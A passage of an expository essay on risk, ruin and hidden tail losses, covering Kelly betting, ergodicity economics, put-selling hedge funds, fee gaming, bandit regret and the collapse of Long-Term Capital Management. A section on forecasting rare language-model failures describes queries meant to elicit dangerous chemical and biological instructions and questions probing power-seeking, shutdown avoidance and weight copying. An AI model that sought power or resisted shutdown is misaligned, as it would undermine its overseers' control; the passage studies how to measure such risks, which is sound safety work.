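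In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson had already argued against the idea that repetition makes an unacceptable bet acceptable. A colleague refused to toss a coin once to win 200 dollars or lose 100, but was willing to do it a hundred times. The chance of losing money over the hundred tosses is only about 1 in 2,300. But if the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series might lead to, he should refuse the last toss whatever has happened before it. He should then refuse the 99th for the same reason, and so on back to the first. This argument does not apply to someone with log utility, who accepts the single toss whenever they have more than 200 dollars.

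Ziemba conceded most of Samuelson's points. Kelly betting maximises expected utility only for log utility, and Thorp himself had shown with Whitley in 1972 that different risk-averse utility functions lead to different decisions. Ziemba also agreed that a long run of good bets can end badly. In 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each with an average gain of 14% of the stake, full Kelly betting turned 1,000 dollars into a median of 17,269, but 13% of players made no profit and the worst result was 18 dollars. With half Kelly, the median was 8,043 dollars, under 5% of players made no profit, and the worst result was 145 dollars. Full Kelly multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 simulations, and half Kelly did so in one.

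Ziemba, who said Thorp agreed with him, defended Kelly and fractional Kelly betting as useful for many investors but did not claim that it was best for all of them. He also cited Harry Markowitz's argument that Kelly betting is best in the long run if a person's utility depends on the growth rate achieved, but need not come close to the best policy if utility depends on final wealth in the same way however long the game lasts. The point at issue is which of these a person should care about, and that can't be derived from the theorems.

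### Risk aversion without taste

The physicist Ole Peters has argued that this choice is not a matter of taste. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) traces several puzzles in economics to the use of expected values where time averages are the relevant quantity. The central model of his approach, known as ergodicity economics, is a person who maximises the time-average growth rate of wealth, so the way wealth changes determines how cautious the person is. Peters and Adamou suggest that an employee with no savings faces roughly additive changes, while someone with large investments faces multiplicative ones. The investor should be more cautious about a given gamble, even if the two have the same temperament. If fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, seeking risk can maximise growth, because a person who gets rich is then likely to stay rich.

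The approach began with the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 1 dollar if that happens on the first toss, 2 dollars on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds 50 cents to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite, but most people would pay only a few dollars to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by supposing that people value money by its logarithm. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters obtained essentially the same formula by asking how a player's wealth would grow if such gambles came one after another. For a player with 1,000 dollars, either argument gives a maximum price of about 6 dollars. Peters objected that Bernoulli had also accepted the square root as a utility function, and that so much freedom in choosing the function can excuse reckless behaviour.

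In the September 2026 version of their paper, Peters and Adamou give an exact criterion: a person should choose the process that, with probability approaching 1 over time, leaves them richer than any alternative would. If some transformation of wealth has an ergodic growth rate, this is the same as maximising the expected change in that transformation, so a person who uses it as their utility function will make the same choices under expected utility theory. That is a theorem, and economists have no reason to dispute it. But Samuelson conceded in 1979 that the log investor meets the criterion, and he still refused to adopt it.

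Samuelson also objected that the criterion relies on an infinite future. Peters (2011), in a paper on the mathematician Karl Menger, replied that the expected value relies on infinitely many parallel universes. A real person may have a long time, but has only one universe. Peters and Gell-Mann concluded that maximising the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity is not rational for an individual.

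Ergodicity economists sum up this criticism in a slogan that Peters and Hulme used as a title: *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*. It describes a person with linear utility who keeps staking everything on the coin that adds 50% or takes away 40%. Their expected utility rises while their actual utility falls towards zero. Peters and Adamou go further, writing that anyone who maximises expected utility is guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. Taken literally, this is false, because Harriet maximises expected utility with a different function and her median wealth grows by about 18% per round, although her wealth falls behind Dick's.

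### The economists' replies

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied that expected utility does not require parallel universes. It ranks probability distributions, and a person can use it for a decision they will make only once, whether or not anyone receives the average. Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage all justified the theory by conditions on consistent preferences, without averaging over people or time. Peters needs to assume ergodicity for his own results.

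They also gave a counterexample to the advice to maximise growth rates. A person with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. In each round, the first always divides wealth by 1,000, while the second multiplies it by 10 with probability 99.99% and by $10^{-200{,}000}$ otherwise. Measured in powers of ten, the growth rate per round is −3 for the first and about −19 for the second. A growth maximiser therefore picks the first and ends with a thousandth of a cent, although the second would leave 10 million dollars with a probability of 99.97%.

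The person in the example has only three rounds, whereas Peters's criterion concerns long periods. Over many thousands of rounds, the second process does almost always end in disaster. The example is an equally strong objection to log utility, under which the fall from a thousandth of a cent to practically nothing counts as an enormous loss. If the unlikely outcome were exactly zero, the growth rate would be minus infinity, and a growth maximiser would accept any certain loss short of everything to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin.

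Doctor and colleagues added that people do not simply try to die rich. They spend more while raising children, for example, and dislike large temporary falls in income. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, developed a similar objection, starting from an investor who divides money between stocks and a safe asset. If stocks have an expected return $\mu$ and a volatility $\sigma$, and the safe return is $r$, an investor with relative risk aversion $\gamma$ should put a share

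$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

of their wealth in stocks. The growth-optimal share is the same with $\gamma = 1$. Suppose stocks return 7% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%. Someone who maximises growth borrows money to hold 125% of their wealth in stocks, while someone with $\gamma = 3$ holds 42%.

Toda then considered a person who earns, spends and invests in youth, middle age and retirement. Economists can use assumptions about income, returns and preferences to calculate how much this person should spend in each period. Toda asked how growth maximisation would solve the same problem, and doubted that anyone would provide an answer. Spending always reduces the growth of wealth, so a person who cared only about growth would spend nothing. Peters and Adamou's 2026 paper covers many more kinds of wealth dynamics, but it still models people who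 only accumulate wealth.

Toda's charge of pseudoscience is weaker than this objection. He based it on a lack of testable predictions, but his own portfolio example contains one. The growth rule's prediction is more specific than that of expected utility theory, because the rule fixes $\gamma$ at 1 for everybody, while expected utility theory lets it vary from person to person. A theory that covers few decisions can still be tested on those decisions.

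Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, described ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argued that it always conflicts with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied in the same journal that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory. They said that Ford and Kay took it to apply only where no measurable uncertainty is left, but that uncertainty is large where the theory applies.

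The 60% coin shows how both descriptions can seem right. After 10,000 tosses, a player who always stakes 20% has a growth rate that is usually within about 0.2 percentage points of 2.0% per toss, but their wealth is often hundreds of millions of times larger or smaller than the median. With more tosses, uncertainty about the growth rate shrinks towards zero even though wealth becomes harder to predict. The reply by Hulme and colleagues corrects the description of the model, but someone like Harriet, who cares about wealth, still has no reason to look only at the growth rate.

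A newer defence rejects the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should still prefer A when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third gamble. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues that people can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or open to exploitation, and offers ergodicity economics as a replacement. But a growth maximiser satisfies the axiom as long as the dynamics stay the same, because they maximise the expected value of one fixed function. They depart from expected utility theory instead because this function changes when the dynamics change, and experimenters can test whether people's choices change in the same way.

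### Experiments with additive and multiplicative gambles

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, ran the first such test, in Copenhagen. Peters, in *The Copenhagen experiment*, wrote that he had no part in designing or running it. Eighteen participants learned how different images changed their money, then made over 600 choices between gambles built from pairs of images. The images added or subtracted fixed amounts in one session and multiplied the participant's money by fixed factors in the other. Growth maximisers would have a $\gamma$ of 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative session. The estimated values were higher in the multiplicative session and lay close to the growth-optimal ones.

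Doctor and colleagues had criticised an early version of this experiment. Each session had 312 choices, but only ten of them, picked at random at the end, counted towards the payment. Meder and colleagues nevertheless analysed each choice as if the participant received its outcome at once. Participants could not work out how their choices affected the final payment, especially in the multiplicative session. People tend to avoid gambles with unclear odds, which could explain why participants were more cautious in that session. Limits on the possible outcomes also meant that the changes were not purely additive or multiplicative.

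In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between stated gambles. Respondents were more cautious with multiplicative gambles, but only when they had to decide quickly.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters and Hulme, repeated the Copenhagen experiment with a larger sample and a preregistered plan in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026). They analysed data from 58 people, none of whom had training in finance or a quantitative subject. In each session, participants watched 135 images change a balance that started at 1,000 points, then made 160 choices between two fifty-fifty gambles, with 2.2 seconds for each choice. The additive images changed the balance by between −407 and +440.5 points, and the multiplicative ones multiplied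 it by between 0.427 and 2.164. The design answered several earlier criticisms by keeping the balance on the screen, updating it immediately after every choice, and making the real payment proportional to the final balance.

The group estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative session (95% interval 0.66 to 1.46). All 58 participants had a higher $\gamma$ in the multiplicative session. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

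These results are strong evidence that people respond to how their money changes. The participants probably differed more than they appear to, because the statistical model pulled each person's estimate towards the group average. The gambling was also artificial, since participants could not lose their own money and the experimenters intervened when a balance became very high or low. The short time limit also matters, because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found an effect only under time pressure.

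It is harder to say which theory the experiment counts against. Skjold and colleagues compared growth maximisation with applying one fixed utility function to the balance after each choice. *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022), which sets out axioms for ergodicity economics, reports sceptics' view that the fair comparison is with expected utility over many periods. Suppose a player has log utility for their final balance, now holds 1,000 points, and is sure to gain 9,000 more in later rounds. In the additive game, 300 points are 3% of that final balance. An analyst who compared them with the current 1,000 would estimate the player's $\gamma$ at about 0.1. In the multiplicative game, each choice scales the final balance, so the estimate would be 1. One fixed utility function can therefore produce both observed values.

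The 9,000 points are only an illustration, and the experimenters' interventions complicate the real case. This explanation also requires people to have log utility for a payment that averaged about 75 dollars. Most economists would expect someone who considers their lifetime wealth to be nearly risk-neutral about so small a sum and to show a $\gamma$ near 0 in both sessions, which the participants did not. The experiment therefore counts against some versions of expected utility theory, but Doctor and colleagues point out that economists have known of such failures for decades and that many already use other theories to describe behaviour. Even a perfect match with growth maximisation would not show that people ought to behave that way.

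### Altruists and double or nothing

Someone who gives money away has a reason to take more risk than someone who spends it. A second million dollars changes a person's own life less than the first, but may save as many strangers' lives. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made this argument before the exchange collapsed in 2022. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he imagined having 100,000 dollars and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. The Kelly criterion recommends staking about 10,000 dollars. He wrote that he would stake about 50,000, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. But a person with linear utility would stake all 100,000. A stake of 50,000 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.76, which is closer to log utility than to linear.

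Samuelson's argument implies that probably going broke is no objection to such an altruist's strategy if their utility really is linear, since they have already taken that into account. A critic has to ask whether the good they do is really proportional to the money, which depends on what other donors do. Suppose the good done for some cause depends on the logarithm of all the money it receives. Other donors provide $9.9 billion, and the altruist has $100 million and can make an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 2% of the $10 billion total, or $200 million, so the altruist should stake everything. They should do so again after one win, but after a second they have $400 million and should stake only about half of it.

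Ergodicity economists can accept this reasoning, because Peters and Adamou allow expected values where many people actually pool the results of separate gambles. It fails if the other donors' money depends on the same bet, for instance because they all hold the same cryptocurrency. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, by Steiner, Robson and Larry Samuelson (not Paul), similarly shows that maximising growth leads to different decision problems depending on whether individuals face separate risks or share the same one. Only the shared risk leads to the growth-optimal portfolio.

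In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, where no other donors could make up for a loss. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth really did double the value, and that he would keep playing double or nothing. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.22, and the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. After 100 rounds, the expected number is 7.2, and the chance that anything is left is about 6 in $10^{30}$.

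A person who values Earths linearly should accept any fixed number of rounds. But if the game has no last round, always accepting one more leads to certain destruction, with an expected value of zero. Stopping after any given number of rounds has a higher expected value than never stopping, but stopping one round later has a higher one still, so there is no best time to stop.

A growth maximiser refuses the first round even if the chance of destruction is one in a trillion. Expected utility theory allows positions between these two. Someone who values two Earths at 1.5 times one Earth, and no Earth at zero, should play a single round only if the chance of success is above two thirds. They would therefore reject Cowen's 51% chance but accept a 99.9% chance.

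## Strategies that usually win and occasionally lose everything

In Cowen's game, the chance of losing everything is part of the rules. In many other gambles, that loss is so rare that the player, and anyone studying the player's results, may never have seen it.

### Doubling after each loss

Gamblers in eighteenth-century France popularised a betting system called the martingale. The player bets 1 unit at even money, doubles the stake after every loss, and returns to 1 unit after every win. If the first three bets lose, the player is down 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units and stakes 8, so a win on the fourth bet leaves a profit of 1 unit.

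A player who starts with a 1-unit bet and doubles it after each loss needs 63 units to cover six losses in a row, because 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. On red at American roulette, six straight losses have a probability of $(20/38)^6$, or 2.1%. Each round ends at the first win or the sixth loss, so it wins 1 unit 97.9% of the time and loses 63 units otherwise, for an average loss of 0.36 units. More than half of players win their first 30 rounds, but only 26% win 63 in a row and so double their money. Betting all 63 units on a single spin doubles the money 47% of the time.

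A larger reserve raises the win rate but also the average loss. With 1,023 units the player can cover ten losses in a row and wins 99.8% of rounds, but the average loss per round rises to 0.67 units because the player stakes more in total. Only a player with infinite money and no table limit is sure to win every round.

In a fair game, the gambler's ruin formula implies that a player who risks $L$ units to win $g$ succeeds with probability $L/(L+g)$. A high win rate by itself is therefore no evidence of an edge, since anyone can win 99% of the time by risking 99 units to gain 1.

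### Selling insurance against crashes

Investors can do something similar by selling put options. A put on a stock index pays its holder if the index falls below an agreed level, the strike price, so its seller is insuring the holder against a crash. The seller keeps the premium in most months and pays out heavily in a few.

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, simulated a fund he named Capital Decimation Partners, which sold puts on the S&P 500 with strike prices about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry. The simulation used actual market prices from 1992 to 1999.

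| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

(The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns.) The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, but gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have concluded that the fund had survived the worst conditions it would face.

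The fund's record did not show its risk of losing everything, which was present from the first trade. In December 1991, with 10 million dollars in capital and the S&P 500 at 387, the fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360 for about 1.06 million dollars. Four weeks later the index had risen to 419 and the fund was up 8.1%. If the index had fallen a little over 19% by the time the puts expired in March, the fund would have lost its entire capital. The index had fallen about 20% in a single day in October 1987, a little over four years before the record began.

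Publishing the fund's positions would have exposed this strategy, but a manager can produce the same payoffs without selling any options. Lo's second imaginary fund trades only shares and cash, buying as a share price falls and selling as it rises, in amounts that copy a sold put. When the price of one stock falls from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Someone reading the trades would probably mistake this for ordinary bargain hunting.

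Spreading money over many funds may not help either. Lo describes two funds whose returns are unrelated except in one period in a thousand, when the same shock hits both. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's own fluctuations, the funds' correlation is about 0.91 during the shock but less than 0.01 overall.

Lo does not object to selling insurance against rare losses. Catastrophe reinsurers do it, and they study the possible losses and set their reserves accordingly. An investor who sees only the monthly returns of Capital Decimation Partners cannot do this.

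### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a fund has a 1.5% chance each month of losing everything and otherwise gains 1%. Its money is multiplied each month by an average of 0.985 × 1.01 ≈ 0.995, an expected loss of about 0.5%. Yet the fund has a $0.985^{36}$, or 58%, chance of surviving 36 months, and if it does, its record will show a gain in every month.

| Months | Funds with a spotless record | Gain those funds report | Average change across all funds |
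|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | 13% | −6% |
| 36 | 58% | 43% | −17% |
| 60 | 40% | 82% | −27% |
| 120 | 16% | 230% | −46% |

If 1,000 such funds open together, about 160 of them will go ten years without a losing month. Lo points out that few databases keep the histories of hedge funds that have closed. An investor who searches a database without those histories would find only the 160.

If a strategy has a hidden, constant chance $h$ of a large loss in each trial, the chance of $n$ clean trials is about $e^{-hn}$, which falls to 5% when $hn$ is about 3. So after $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on $h$ is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 36 clean months, the bound is about 8% a month, far above the 1.5% that makes the fund a bad investment. Ruling out 1.5% at the same confidence level takes about 200 clean months, or nearly 17 years.

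To rule out a hazard of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 2,500 years for a fund that reports monthly. Even a system ten times safer than required, with a hazard of 1 in 100,000, has a 26% chance of failing at least once during such a test. An agent that will take a million steps needs a much lower hazard, about 1 in 100 million, to keep its total chance of ruin below 1%. Testing for that would require about 300 million clean trials.

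Estimating the rate of a rare event takes even more data than ruling out a high rate. Lo calculates that if an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, estimating that probability to within two percentage points takes 475 years of observations.

Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The result is an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate when the trial was small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers who see "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. Likewise, 30,000 clean trials of a learning agent prove much less than the formula suggests if the tests are easier than real use or if nobody would notice a failure.

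### Why fee contracts reward imitators

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows why it is so hard for investors to avoid dangerous funds by paying managers in a way that only skilled ones would accept. In its example, a manager called Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat the return on government bonds by 10 percentage points. Oz then sells about 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability happens during the year. The contracts sell at a fair price of $100,000 each and bring in about $11 million. Oz puts all the money in government bonds that yield 4%.

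There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. Otherwise, the fund pays out $111 million and has $4.5 million left. Oz charges 2% of the fund's money each year, plus 20% of returns above the bond rate. On average, these fees total more than $19 million over five years, and Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund without having had a bad year.

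The same method can imitate any record. A manager who wants to beat the benchmark by a factor $x$ in some period sells contracts on an event that has probability $1 - 1/x$. The fund then grows by the factor $x$ relative to the benchmark with probability $1/x$ and otherwise loses everything. If the factors in the record multiply to $G$, the imitator matches the record with probability $1/G$. Beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years gives $G = 1.34$, so an imitator succeeds 74% of the time and can expect at least 74% of the fees that a skilled manager would earn.

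Delaying the fee until the end does not solve the problem. Suppose the benchmark doubles in ten years and the manager then receives 20% of the gain above it. On a $100 million fund, someone who fakes a 3% annual advantage has a 74% chance of collecting about $13.8 million. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund also does little, since the imitator's investment breaks even on average and the fees are extra income.

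Penalties look more promising. Suppose each manager must deposit 10 million dollars and forfeits it if the fund fails. The imitator has a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so the scheme is worthwhile only if success pays more than about 3.4 million. But a skilled manager could have invested the deposit and earned an extra 34% on it over the ten years, so they also need to be paid more than 3.4 million. In general, both managers require a fee above

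$$\text{deposit} \times (G - 1),$$

and any contract that keeps out the imitator keeps out the skilled manager too. This argument assumes that the imitator cares only about expected money. A cautious imitator might be put off by a deposit that a confident skilled manager would accept.

The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), also analyzes clawbacks, which require managers to return earlier bonuses after a loss. It finds that imitators still capture a sizable share of the fees. No contract based only on past returns separates skilled managers from imitators. Investors also need to know the manager's positions and strategy, and Lo's second fund suggests that positions alone may not be enough.

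Statisticians can still test whether a record is too good to be an imitation. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) applies to fund managers much the same test as the one for a gambler's edge. Twentyfold growth, after adjusting for the market, is significant at the 5% level, whatever the strategy's hidden risk of loss. The fund that gains 1% a month would need 301 months without a loss to pass. The rule of three gives almost the same answer. The fund makes money on average only if its hazard is below 0.99% a month, and ruling out a higher hazard takes about 300 months without a loss.

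To show what the test protects against, Foster and colleagues built an artificial fund that tracked the S&P 500 and gained an extra 2% every six months, but had a 2% chance of losing everything each time. A standard significance test on the fund's record found overwhelming evidence of skill, with a t-statistic of 17. The new test gave a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, passed the new test with a p-value of 0.013, and a more powerful variant gave 0.00095. But if an investor picked Berkshire because it had done best out of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 500 × 0.00095, or 0.475.

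### Learners that select hidden tails

A program that chooses policies by their average reward in a limited number of trials has the same problem as the investor. Suppose policy A always earns 1 point, while policy B earns 1.1 points but has a 1 in 500 chance on each trial of losing 100. B's true average is 0.90. But in 100 trials, B has an 82% chance of showing no loss, and then it looks better than A.

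More candidates make this worse. If there are ten policies like B and one like A, at least one B will almost certainly have a clean record after 100 trials, and the program will choose it. Even after 1,000 trials of each policy, this happens 77% of the time. The program isn't designed to favor risk, but it picks the highest average, and the highest averages belong to risky policies whose losses have not yet occurred.

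Theorists have found a different hidden tail in the learning algorithms themselves. Herbert Robbins and T. L. Lai proved in 1985 that a bandit algorithm that works across a whole class of problems must have an expected regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pulls. Researchers then designed algorithms that reach this limit. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that these algorithms have heavy-tailed regret. For most continuous reward distributions,

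$$P(\text{regret} > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for large $x$, up to the number of pulls times a constant. (The approximation gives the right power of $x$ but ignores slower-growing factors.) Most runs go well, while a few have regret that grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

The cause is bad luck with the best option. Suppose one slot machine gives 1 point 60% of the time and another gives 1 point 50% of the time. One optimised algorithm, KL-UCB, works like the optimistic rule described earlier, with a more precise bonus. If the better machine gives nothing in its first $N$ tries, the algorithm returns to it only after about $2^N$ pulls in total. If the first 20 tries all give nothing, the algorithm stays on the worse machine for most of a million pulls and loses almost 100,000 points. The expected regret over a million pulls is only about 70 points.

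The chance of those 20 failures is $0.4^{20}$, or about 1 in 90 million. With continuous rewards, early results can be so bad that they would be almost equally surprising from either machine, and the chance is then closer to 1 in a million. The opposite mistake, overrating the worse machine, is much less likely to last, because the algorithm keeps pulling a machine it overrates and the good luck would have to continue for most of the million pulls.

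Optimised algorithms are also sensitive to wrong assumptions. Fan and Glynn consider one designed for normally distributed rewards with a known variance. If the best option's rewards have a higher variance than assumed, expected regret can grow as a power of the number of pulls instead of its logarithm. If the variance is underestimated by enough, regret grows almost as fast as the number of pulls.

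More exploration makes very large regret less likely. Multiplying the amount of exploration by $1+b$ changes the tail of the regret distribution to about $x^{-(1+b)}$ or lighter. Doubling exploration therefore reduces the chance of a regret above 10,000 from roughly 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 100 million, but it also roughly doubles the expected regret. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) studies regret tails for more general reward distributions.

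This remedy works because a bandit can always go back to a machine it has neglected. If some actions can ruin the agent, extra exploration protects it against neglecting a good option but gives it more chances to try a fatal one. (Bandits with a limited budget face both problems.)

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Developers may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If none of the 1,000 test queries produces a dangerous answer, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 dangerous answers in 100,000 queries.

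In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring how likely each query was to cause a failure. A language model chooses its output at random from many possibilities, so a query that got a harmless answer may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and either calculate it from the model's output probabilities or estimate it by running the query many times.

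They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q(n)$ has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the riskiest in a million about 1 in 15.

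Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each test set and checked the forecasts against much larger sets. One experiment used queries meant to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones. But some errors were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

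The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. For these questions, the queries varied the instructions that set the model's role, and the average error in the highest probability was 0.05. Answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

Small probabilities also add up over many queries, as small hazards do over many steps, so a harmful answer can become likely even if no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

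A developer can rerun a query in a closed test, where a harmful answer need not hurt anyone, but an investor cannot rerun last August to see how often a fund would have collapsed. The developer's forecast still depends on an assumption about the tail, as the insurer's did, and Jones and colleagues checked the forecast only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, whereas an attacker changes the query after each failed attempt.

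## Long-Term Capital Management and other collapses of leveraged models

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a Connecticut hedge fund that began trading in February 1994 and lost more than 90% of its capital in 1998. John Meriwether, a well-known bond trader, ran it with partners who included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, two founders of option pricing theory. The fund came within days of bankruptcy even though the partners had measured their risks carefully, added safety margins and tested for disasters.

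### Small gaps and borrowed money

LTCM looked for similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. For example, investors pay slightly more for the newest 30-year US Treasury bond than for a slightly older one, because the newest is easier to sell. That premium shrinks as the bond ages. LTCM would buy the older bond and short-sell the newer one, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. A change in interest rates moves both prices about equally, so the fund gained if the gap closed, whichever way rates went.

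Such gaps are tiny, so the trades pay well only with borrowed money. In *Arbitrage* (2006), MacKenzie describes a $5 billion position for which LTCM set aside only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital. LTCM earned $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7% of the position but 28% to 35% of the capital.

LTCM's investors earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and just under 20% in 1997, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets report *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). At the end of 1997, the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which left $4.8 billion in capital, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. This raised its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital.

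### How the models set position size

LTCM estimated how much each gap was likely to fluctuate and how closely its trades moved together, and combined these estimates into a value-at-risk figure for the whole fund. Feridun's *Value at Risk* (2005) reports that LTCM then chose the positions with the highest expected return that kept the fund's estimated risk no higher than that of the US stock market.

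The partners chose cautious numbers. One important gap was the US swap spread, the difference between the fixed rate on an interest-rate swap and the yield on a government bond. Its standard deviation had been about 0.12 percentage points a year, and LTCM assumed 0.15. Five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or less between the fund's trades, but LTCM also ran its analyses with correlations of about 0.3. The model predicted annual volatility of 14.5% in the fund's value. The actual figure was 11%, and LTCM had told investors to expect 20%. LTCM also examined the effects of a stock market crash and a failure of European monetary union, and bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default.

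According to *Risk Budgeting*, LTCM gave its investors standard deviations of $45 million a day and $206 million a month, on capital of about $5 billion. The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by the square root of 21, roughly the number of trading days in a month. That calculation is correct only if a loss on one day does not make a loss on the next day more likely.

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, criticises LTCM for using the same estimates to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Suppose a fund has many independent trades available, all with an expected excess return of 2% and a true volatility of 4%, but it estimates the volatility at 3% for half of them and 5% for the rest. The Kelly rule sizes each trade in proportion to its expected excess return divided by its variance, so the fund stakes 2.8 times as much on the trades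 that look safer. The portfolio's true volatility is then 22% higher than the fund's estimate, even though its volatility estimates for the individual trades average the correct 4%.

LTCM's margins could have absorbed random errors of that size. Jorion's more serious criticism is that this method favours trades that look like safe profits in recent data but are bets against extreme events. LTCM also made such bets openly. In 1997 it sold five-year stock index options priced for a volatility of 20% or more, when the S&P 500's volatility had been between 10% and 13% for several years.

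### Leverage and modelling errors

Suppose a trade earns 2% a year more than the cost of borrowing, with a volatility of 4%. If a fund keeps its leverage at $L$, its growth rate above the safe interest rate is approximately

$$g(L) = 0.02L - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.04)^2L^2 = 0.02L - 0.0008L^2 .$$

This is the Kelly growth curve, with leverage in place of the stake. It peaks at a leverage of 12.5 and falls to zero at 25. The table also shows what happens if the true volatility is 8%.

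| Leverage | Growth rate at 4% volatility | Growth rate at 8% volatility | Fall in assets that wipes out the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 32% |
| 6.25 | 9.4% | 0% | 16% |
| 12.5 | 12.5% | −25% | 8% |
| 25 | 0% | −150% | 4% |

These growth rates are changes in the logarithm of capital, so a rate of −150% means losing about 78% of capital in a year. Smaller errors also matter, since at a leverage of 12.5 the growth rate falls to zero if volatility is 5.7% instead of 4%.

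A rise in correlations can increase a fund's volatility even if no single trade becomes more volatile. LTCM had 13 major positions in August 1998. By the formula for pooling gambles with correlated outcomes, the volatility of 13 equally large and equally volatile positions doubles if all their correlations rise from 0.1 to 0.7. A fund that had assumed correlations of 0.3 would still have 43% more volatility than it expected, which is enough to eliminate all growth at full Kelly.

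By its own estimates, however, LTCM was betting far less than full Kelly, because its hedged assets fluctuated much less than those in the example. If it expected to earn 15% a year above the safe rate with a volatility of 14.5%, full Kelly positions would have been about seven times as large.

### From the Russian default to the rescue

On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. LTCM had little money in Russia, but frightened investors everywhere moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, which were often the ones LTCM had sold short. On August 21, LTCM lost $550 million, about twelve times its stated daily standard deviation.

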